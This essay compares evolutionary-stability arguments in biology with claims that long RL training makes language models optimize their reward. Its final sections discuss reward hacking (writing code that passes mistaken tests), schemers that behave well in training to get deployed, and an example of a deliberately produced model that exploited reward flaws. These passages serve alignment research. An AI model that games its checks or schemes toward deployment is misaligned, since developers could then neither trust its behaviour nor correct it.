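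Gene flow is a more convincing explanation for the spiders than it would be for most failed predictions, because researchers looked for independent evidence of it. Riechert and Maynard Smith found that the two populations differ genetically, and later work found high gene flow into the riverside one. The case is weaker for the Michigan digger wasps. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins suggested that gene flow could explain why these wasps did not fit their second model, but Grodwohl and Parker describe this as a conjecture. If biologists can blame gene flow whenever a prediction fails, they learn very little from the failures.

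In two of the best-known field tests, therefore, the predictions fitted only one of the two populations studied. This sample is far too small to estimate how often living populations are near an ESS, and researchers did not choose the species at random. A good fit is also less informative than it looks. Grodwohl and Parker stress that such studies assume the trait is optimal and use the fit to judge whether the biologist has identified the right selective forces, not to test that assumption.

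However, I don't think the spider study is a reason to map the genes for fighting. The researchers needed an estimate of how many spiders move between habitats, and they could have calculated gene flow from almost any set of loci.

### Explaining a trait by its advantage

Birch argues that even if the grassland spiders are at an ESS, the best response to how other spiders fight doesn't fully explain how they fight, because under the streetcar theory itself, selection often cannot reach the optimum until mutation removes a genetic obstacle. If one human population had the hypothetical allele N, which protects against malaria without causing anaemia, and another still had A and S, the advantage of resistance would be the same in both, so only the history of mutation would explain the difference between them. No advantage explains why *Triturus* newts lose half their embryos, either.

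Birch takes from Angela Potochnik a distinction between two ways of using a model of an optimal trait. In the strong use, biologists treat selection as the only important influence on the trait. In the weak use, they claim only that the model correctly represents what selection contributed. The theorems about endpoints give some support to the weak use, since they show why a population at an ESS stays there, but they don't support the strong use. Birch thinks even the weak use is ambitious.

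#### Optimality without mutation

Alan Grafen, who named the phenotypic gambit, has tried to connect selection with optimal traits without relying on mutation. In his models, a population is at equilibrium if selection is not expected to change any gene frequency and no available trait would be selected for. He proved that both conditions hold if and only if every individual has the best available trait.

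The A/S population is not an equilibrium under Grafen's definition, because malaria resistance is still fitter than the alternatives. It therefore doesn't contradict him, although its allele frequencies are stable and most people lack the best trait. A population entirely of AS people does meet the definition, even though its allele frequencies will start to change once AA and SS children are born. Birch quotes Grafen's concession that this seems "to contain an element of evasion".

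Birch first concluded that the proofs do not support the claim about optimal individuals. He later allowed a more charitable reading, on which Grafen has redefined equilibrium much as Hammerstein did. On either reading, nobody has shown that populations tend to reach equilibria of this kind. Even if the mathematics leaves out mutation, the A/S population still needs a new allele to reach one.

#### Heterozygotes that change the game

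The philosopher Hannah Rubin argued in 2016 that genetics can also change the game itself. If heterozygotes behave differently from both homozygotes, they are a new kind of opponent, and the homozygotes' fitness then depends on how common heterozygotes are. She doubted that phenotypic predictions are reliable under all plausible genetic assumptions, even in the long term.

Rock–paper–scissors can illustrate the problem. Suppose a diploid population consists of AA animals, which play Rock, and a few aa animals arrive, which play Scissors. As before, winners have a fitness of 3.5, losers 1, and equals 2. Rock beats Scissors, so a biologist who had seen only these two types would expect the newcomers to disappear. But suppose they mate with the residents and their Aa offspring play Paper. Paper beats Rock, so allele a has a λ of 3.5/2, or 1.75. With these payoffs, selection favours a at every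 frequency, and the population ends up playing Scissors, contrary to the biologist's prediction.

A defender of the streetcar theory has two replies. First, the biologist left Paper off the list of strategies, which would spoil a prediction in an asexual species too. Second, the all-Scissors population is only at a temporary stop, because a mutation that makes all its carriers play Rock has a λ of 1.75 and will invade.

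*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Phenotypic Overdominance* (Van Dooren, 2000) offers some support for the second reply. Phenotypic overdominance means that heterozygotes have a more extreme trait than either homozygote, and Van Dooren concludes that it can emerge but will probably be lost. I find these replies fairly convincing in defence of the first claim, about lasting endpoints, but less so for the third. We can't explain why the population plays Scissors now without mentioning that Aa animals play Paper, and nothing about the behaviour of the two original types would have suggested that.

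### Studying behaviour without studying genes

The theorists who developed the streetcar theory did not claim that biologists could ignore genetics. *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection* describes its subject as the genetic conditions under which optimality models give the same results as explicit genetic models. Biologists have to study a particular animal's genetics to know whether those conditions hold for it.

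Behavioural ecologists were already using optimization models before this theory offered a justification for them. A year before Eshel and Feldman's first paper on new mutants in two-locus models, Riechert and Hammerstein (1983) reported that many ecologists expected optimization models to remain the main framework for thinking about the evolution of traits. This fits Grodwohl and Parker's suspicion that Eshel's scheme mostly reassured people who already used ESS methods. Parker was one of those people, which makes the remark more credible. But the remark is a judgement about the theory's influence and doesn't bear on whether its theorems are correct.

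Schwartz's history of the dispute, *Population Genetics and Sociobiology*, presents the theory as an attempt to reconcile two traditions. One emphasizes genetic complexity, and the other uses models with the simplest possible genetics and regards selection as a process that makes organisms fitter. The reconciliation works better in theory than in practice, because field workers seldom know which tradition's timescale applies to the animals they are studying.

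#### Birch's more modest role for the gambit

Birch proposes that biologists keep the phenotypic gambit but claim less for it. He regards it as a good way to generate hypotheses, because it makes biologists focus on things they can measure, such as fitness effects and population structure. But he argues that a prediction that is right only because the genetics happened to be favourable is right by luck. Biologists should therefore not count a hypothesis as knowledge until they know the trait's genetic architecture and whether it is compatible with the hypothesis.

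This standard seems too strict for some traits. When genes on ordinary chromosomes control the sex ratio, the Shaw–Mohler equation shows that a wide range of genetic architectures lead to equal numbers of males and females. A biologist who predicts equal numbers is therefore not relying on luck and doesn't need to know which architecture the species has. Birch's warning applies much more strongly to traits like those in the two diploid Hawk–Dove species, where the same payoffs led to one half Hawks in one species and two thirds in the other. For such traits, a prediction that fits one population well gives little reason to expect a good fit in the next.

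#### Whether genomic data changes the bargain

Van Cleve, by contrast, suggests that independence from genetics may be less useful now that genomic data is plentiful. It was valuable when biologists knew almost nothing about the genes of most species, because it let them apply one method everywhere. In his view, a method that can't use the new data may also be less useful. He doesn't conclude that ESS analysis is obsolete. For many traits the ESS is sensitive to genetics, so better genetic data can make its predictions more accurate.

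Birch disagrees about the facts. He says that even in a "post-genomic" age, biologists lack the relevant data for the vast majority of traits in the vast majority of species. So far, he seems to be right about fighting. Genomes are now easy to sequence, but the studies of gamecocks and sticklebacks found regions associated with fighting without showing how combinations of alleles change an animal's behaviour, which a model with several loci needs. Van Cleve's advice is more useful for traits such as insecticide resistance, where researchers already know which changes in which gene are responsible.

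#### What identical behaviour can hide

Even when a phenotypic prediction is right, the genes may determine what happens next. In a workshop talk, Weissing (2018) pointed out that very different networks of genes can produce the same behaviour, so many of them can coexist unnoticed for a long time. When conditions change, selection can act on this hidden variation and the population can adapt quickly. He concluded that models with such mechanisms can make quite different predictions from models without them.

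In one of the two balanced populations from the sex-ratio example, every mother has 50% sons. In the other, half the mothers have 20% sons and half have 80%, so the overall sex ratio is the same. If sons come to take more resources to raise than daughters, selection will favour fewer sons. The second population can respond in the next generation, because mothers who have mostly daughters are already common, while the first may have to wait for a mutation. A biologist can therefore ignore genetics when explaining why the sexes are equally common in either population, but has to find out which population it is to predict how soon the ratio will change.

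## What a similar argument about long AI training runs would need to show

Developers train an artificial neural network in many small steps, each meant to improve its score on some objective. One could argue, as with long-term evolution, that after enough training the particulars of the network's starting point and architecture no longer matter, and it behaves as if it were optimizing its training objective. If so, someone who knew only the objective could predict the network's behaviour, as a biologist predicts how often an animal fights without knowing its genes.

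### How training changes a network

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. In gradient descent, a program measures the network's error, calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect that error, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it fastest. A large language model (LLM) begins with pretraining, where it uses this method to learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents.

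Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The objective in RL is the average reward. Most of the experiments below use maths or programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A common method compares attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, each counts as zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

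### Which obstacles carry over

The streetcar theorems show that heterozygotes and recombination cannot hold a population at a poor equilibrium for ever if mutation can produce a wide enough range of alleles. Neural networks have neither heterozygotes nor recombination, so they don't have the problem that the theorems solve. Each version of a network inherits all the parameters of the previous version, changed only by the latest update, much like the haploid inheritance that the phenotypic gambit assumes.

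Neural networks face the obstacles that the theorems assume are absent. Better variants have to arise, and there has to be a route to the endpoint on which every step is an improvement. The biological theory therefore gives a useful list of conditions to check, but almost no evidence that a network meets them.

Gradient descent has a clear advantage over mutation because the gradient points towards improvement, while mutations arise whether or not they are useful. RL loses part of this advantage because it can reward only what the model happens to try.

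For the claim about training to hold, five things would have to be true:

1. The objective stays the same for long enough.
2. The model keeps trying behaviour that scores better than its usual behaviour.
3. Improvements raise the reward while they are still small.
4. The network remains able to learn.
5. Separate training runs arrive at the same behaviour.

### Whether the objective stays fixed

Developers usually train a model in stages with different objectives. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model first on worked examples and then with RL. The RL stage used 8,000 problems of medium difficulty, and the average score was highest after the second of three passes through them.

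This would not matter if the last stage were long enough to erase the effects of the earlier ones, but RL has often been short compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. The paper also notes that RL budgets have since grown more than tenfold between some generations of models. This evidence is therefore getting weaker.

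The objective can also change within a stage. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. A model that solves every problem is still the best possible one, but for a model that can't, dropping the easy problems changes which improvements count toward the objective.

Developers are another source of selection. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that companies test a model before releasing it and change the training if they dislike the results. A model that earns the highest reward by cheating may fail these tests. To predict what survives, one would need to know what developers look for as well as how they calculate the reward, and both can change from one model to the next. Eshel and Feldman's condition that selection stay the same therefore looks hard to meet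 over a whole training process, though a single long RL run may come close.

### Whether better behaviour keeps turning up

A model that never tries a better method cannot receive a reward for it. To find out what a model is able to try, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

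pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original (base) models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

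RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 drops from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes the model use its existing methods more reliably without adding new ones. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation resembles the arrival of alleles from another population.

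*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this picture for a small model. The model's most likely answer to 29 school maths problems was wrong before RL and right afterwards, but the base model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did produce a real but modest improvement in reasoning.

#### Why variety disappears

RL also tends to reduce the variety of a model's attempts. Researchers measure this variety as entropy, which is high when many continuations of a text are about equally likely and low when one dominates. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy mainly to updates that make successful pieces of text more likely. Developers can make the model's choices more random, but earlier work described in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that this only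 postpones the loss. Low entropy also doesn't fully explain why a trained model can solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's answers to the base model's level, the trained model still solved fewer.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers are training on the wrong problems. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, p is about 1/8, and the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so more practice cannot make it newly solvable. But practice still makes the model favour a few familiar solutions, which can reduce its success on other problems.

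Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th rounds, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. This was possible because their reward was −1 for a wrong answer, so the model learned to avoid its usual mistakes even when every attempt failed.

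The newly solvable problems are good but not conclusive evidence against a strict limit set by the base model. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so some of the apparently new abilities could be ones the base model already had but rarely showed.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) plausibly reconciles these results. In its controlled experiments, RL added abilities only when pretraining had not already covered the task well and the problems were just beyond what the model could do. Pretraining often covers standard maths benchmarks well, which would explain why studies that use them find so few new abilities.

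#### A plateau that ended

The RL project ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps, until its scores levelled off. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training this model from step 3,000 in two runs, one with 16 attempts per problem, as before, and the other with 512.

| | Extra training time | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3,000 steps | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
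| 16 attempts per problem | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

With 512 attempts, all three scores were still rising after 174 hours. Liu and colleagues' explanation for the plateau is that training, by making successful attempts more likely, can make untried correct answers less likely. A correct answer with a 0.1% probability on each attempt has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 attempts and a 40% chance among 512. The number of attempts therefore acts like population size, since small populations also lose useful variants by chance.

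The plateau was a temporary stop, and treating it as the final one would have led to a wrong conclusion about the limits of RL. But the gains after it were only one or two points, and on a few benchmarks neither method made consistent progress. Even 512 attempts are few compared with the number of possible answers. The longer run made about 20 million attempts, so a behaviour that appears once in a billion attempts had only a 2% chance of appearing at all.

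### Whether small improvements are rewarded

If a model is rewarded only for complete success, it gets no reward for a slightly better attempt that still falls short. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns nothing, just as haemoglobin C may bring little benefit to people with only one copy.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers then tried three kinds of training:

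- With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model made no progress.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, still producing almost no complete solutions.
- With partial credit first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence that RL can teach a method that the base model almost never uses. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the path training takes. All three kinds of training gave the highest reward to a program that passes every test, but only one produced such a program. Partial credit is easy to give in programming because a computer can count the tests passed, but Sun and colleagues note that grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes a lot of resources.

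#### Grokking and temporary stops

Researchers call a sudden late improvement of this kind grokking. The name comes from experiments in which small networks learned arithmetic. A network would answer its training examples correctly early on but fail on new ones, and only much later learn the general rule. Its training score had levelled off long before, so someone watching only that score would have expected no further change.

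A long flat stretch followed by a jump does not always mean that the network was stuck. Suppose that a single parameter z sets the probability p of using the right method, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and that only the right method earns a reward. The average reward is then p. In the simplest form of RL, training changes z in proportion to the slope dp/dz, which is p(1 − p), so p grows at a rate proportional to

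p²(1 − p)².

In RL, the probability p of a better-rewarded action rises very slowly while p is small. The rise from 0.1% to 1% takes about four times as long as the rise from 1% to 99%. For a haploid allele with a constant advantage, the first rise takes only about a quarter as long as the second. A flat score in RL is therefore even weaker evidence of an endpoint than a stable trait is in biology.

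Sun and colleagues' model was probably in a similar position during its 450 steps without improvement. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% would have produced about four rewarded attempts per step. Before partial credit was introduced, the model had no successes to learn from, and training longer without it would probably not have helped.

### Whether the network can keep learning

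The streetcar theory assumes that useful mutations keep arriving no matter how long evolution has been going on. Neural networks may lose their equivalent, the ability to keep learning. This problem, known as loss of plasticity, means that a network learns new material more slowly or less well than it once did, whether or not it remembers the old material.

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues found the problem in image-recognition networks that trained for a long time on changing data, and smaller networks lost plasticity sooner, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for it in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion pieces of text in each, then repeated the sequence. After every cycle,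 they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at learning it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters after the seventh. Before each language, the researchers reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps a record of recent updates, so the decline came from the models' parameters.

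Larger models train for longer before the decline, but this delay grows more slowly than model size. This could matter because, as Liu and colleagues recount, computing power is used most efficiently when the amount of training text increases in proportion to the model's size. If a model 100 times as large takes only 10 times as long to reach the decline, but trains for 100 times as long, it will reach the decline after a smaller fraction of its training. It is uncertain whether the pattern continues that far, since the largest model in the experiment had less than a quarter as many parameters as the ProRL model.

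*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) criticizes most experiments for switching tasks abruptly, and finds loss of plasticity less serious when tasks change gradually. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a decline even when the mixture of languages stayed the same, so abrupt changes cannot be the only cause.

Developers may be able to restore plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) lists several signs of its loss, such as units that no longer respond and parameters that keep growing, and several remedies, such as moving the parameters partway back towards fresh starting values. When parameters are large, each update is also smaller relative to them. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that making the updates large enough again can bring back much of the learning seen early in training. If these methods work at scale,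 developers can meet the plasticity requirement by intervening, but not simply by training for longer.

### Whether separate runs converge

Khatri and colleagues provide the best evidence that long runs are predictable. They describe how a model's success rate R on new problems of the same kind rises with the amount of computing power C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point where the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of the gain by three times C_mid. A curve fitted to the first half of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the second half. Three runs of the final recipe gave estimated ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

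The ceiling is partly an assumption, because every curve of this form has one. In Lenski's experiment with bacteria, a curve without a ceiling fitted better than one with a ceiling. In AI training, a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so some ceiling must exist, but it need not be the fitted value.

A bigger problem for the parallel claim is that the ceiling depends on details unrelated to the objective, whereas an ESS depends only on the payoffs. For example, the program that generates the attempts and the program that updates the model round their numbers slightly differently. Reducing these rounding errors in the last layer of the network raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. But the rounding errors made little difference to the same model once Khatri and colleagues had improved the rest of the recipe, so perhaps better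 methods make such details matter less.

Models with matching scores can also behave differently, just as different genotypes can produce the same sex ratio. AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discusses this problem in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He contrasts high path dependence, where the final model depends on the order in which it learned things, with low path dependence, where similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution.

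As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites a study that trained copies of the language model BERT on the same data. Some pairs of copies handled new kinds of examples in the same way, while others handled them completely differently. Among RL runs with identical settings, some can also learn the task while others learn almost nothing. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites grokking, where the network eventually finds the exact rule however it behaved earlier in training. He also cites work in which gradient descent found particular solutions about as often as they appeared among randomly sampled parameters that performed well. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

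The arithmetic networks are weak evidence about language models, because an arithmetic task has one exact rule that fits every example. The BERT study seems closer to the case that matters, where many rules fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs.

### What the model would be optimizing

If a training process met all five requirements, the model's behaviour would be close to optimal for the reward that the developers actually measured, on the kinds of task they used.

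The reward can differ from what the developers wanted. Many maths experiments accept an answer only if the model puts it in a box. Chen and colleagues point out that this rewards the expected format as well as good reasoning, and they attribute part of the early gains from RL to format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that format accounted for much more of the improvement than reasoning did. Rewarding the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked six very hard problems that an RL-trained model had occasionally answered correctly, and found valid reasoning for only four.

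The format example is harmless, but the same pressure favours cheating. Suppose 5% of the tests in a set of programming tasks are wrong. A model that always writes the program the user wants passes 95% of the tests, while one that writes whatever will pass, even when the test is plainly mistaken, passes 100%. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that if the reward has flaws like this, training favours some other motivations more than the ones developers intend.

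More training does not correct a flaw in the reward, and may make the flaw matter more. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish RL without cheating in ways that would have raised their reward, because they never tried those cheats. Incomplete training has therefore protected developers from some of the mistakes in their rewards. A run that satisfied the parallel claim would remove this protection. Unless they are confident in the reward, developers who want a model to behave as intended should not hope for the claim to hold.

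The argument supports even weaker conclusions about tasks outside training. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% after the fifth pass, while the rate on new problems stayed at about 72%. In an example Hubinger gives, researchers rewarded a network for reaching a gold coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right edge of the screen, so the network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviours earn the full reward as long as the coin stays there. Moving the coin during training makes their rewards differ, but developers can make such changes only for differences they have thought of.

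### From selection to motives

Mallen and Shlegeris use selection to predict what might motivate an AI system. They define a motivation for X as a pattern in the network that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. This definition is meant to help predict behaviour, and they do not claim that the network contains a separate part corresponding to a motive. Motivations gain influence if the actions they produce earn a high reward.

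They describe three kinds of model that could earn the highest possible reward:

- A fitness-seeker pursues the reward itself, or something closely tied to keeping its influence, such as being deployed (put to use).
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training because deployment would help it reach that goal.
- A model with a patchwork of motivations has a different one for each kind of task, and together they happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

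Training cannot distinguish between these models if they behave identically whenever the reward is measured, but they may behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might seek power once it had the chance, while a patchwork might keep behaving much as it did in training. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a real model with context-dependent motives of this sort, which Anthropic researchers produced for study. It exploited flaws in the reward when programming but behaved well in conversation.

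Mallen and Shlegeris consider influences other than the reward to decide which kind is most likely. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a patchwork. There are many possible long-term goals, which favours schemers. Simple habits are faster to carry out than reasoning about how to get deployed, which favours the patchwork. Pretraining on human writing may favour the motives that developers intend. Nobody knows how much weight each of these influences deserves. They also include some of the accidents of starting point and architecture that long training was supposed to make irrelevant. Even if those accidents stopped affecting rewarded behaviour, they could still determine the motive behind it.

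Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that high path dependence would make their approach much less useful. For example, a model might cheat crudely early on, receive a penalty, and never try a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded. Its final behaviour would then depend on a chance event near the start, however long training continued.

Some readers also objected that the approach ignores reflection, in which an advanced system reasons about its own goals and changes them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, accepts this as the most important omission. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked how the approach applies to systems that keep learning after deployment, since selection then has no clear end. The streetcar theory has a similar difficulty with environments that keep changing.

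*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the more basic objection that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. If so, there may be no single correct answer to whether a given model is a schemer or a patchwork. But experiments can still show what the model will do in some situations that training did not cover. In Mallen and Shlegeris's "honest test", developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward should accept, even if it can predict that the developers will then retrain it. A model with the intended motives should refuse, but so should a schemer that wants to be deployed.
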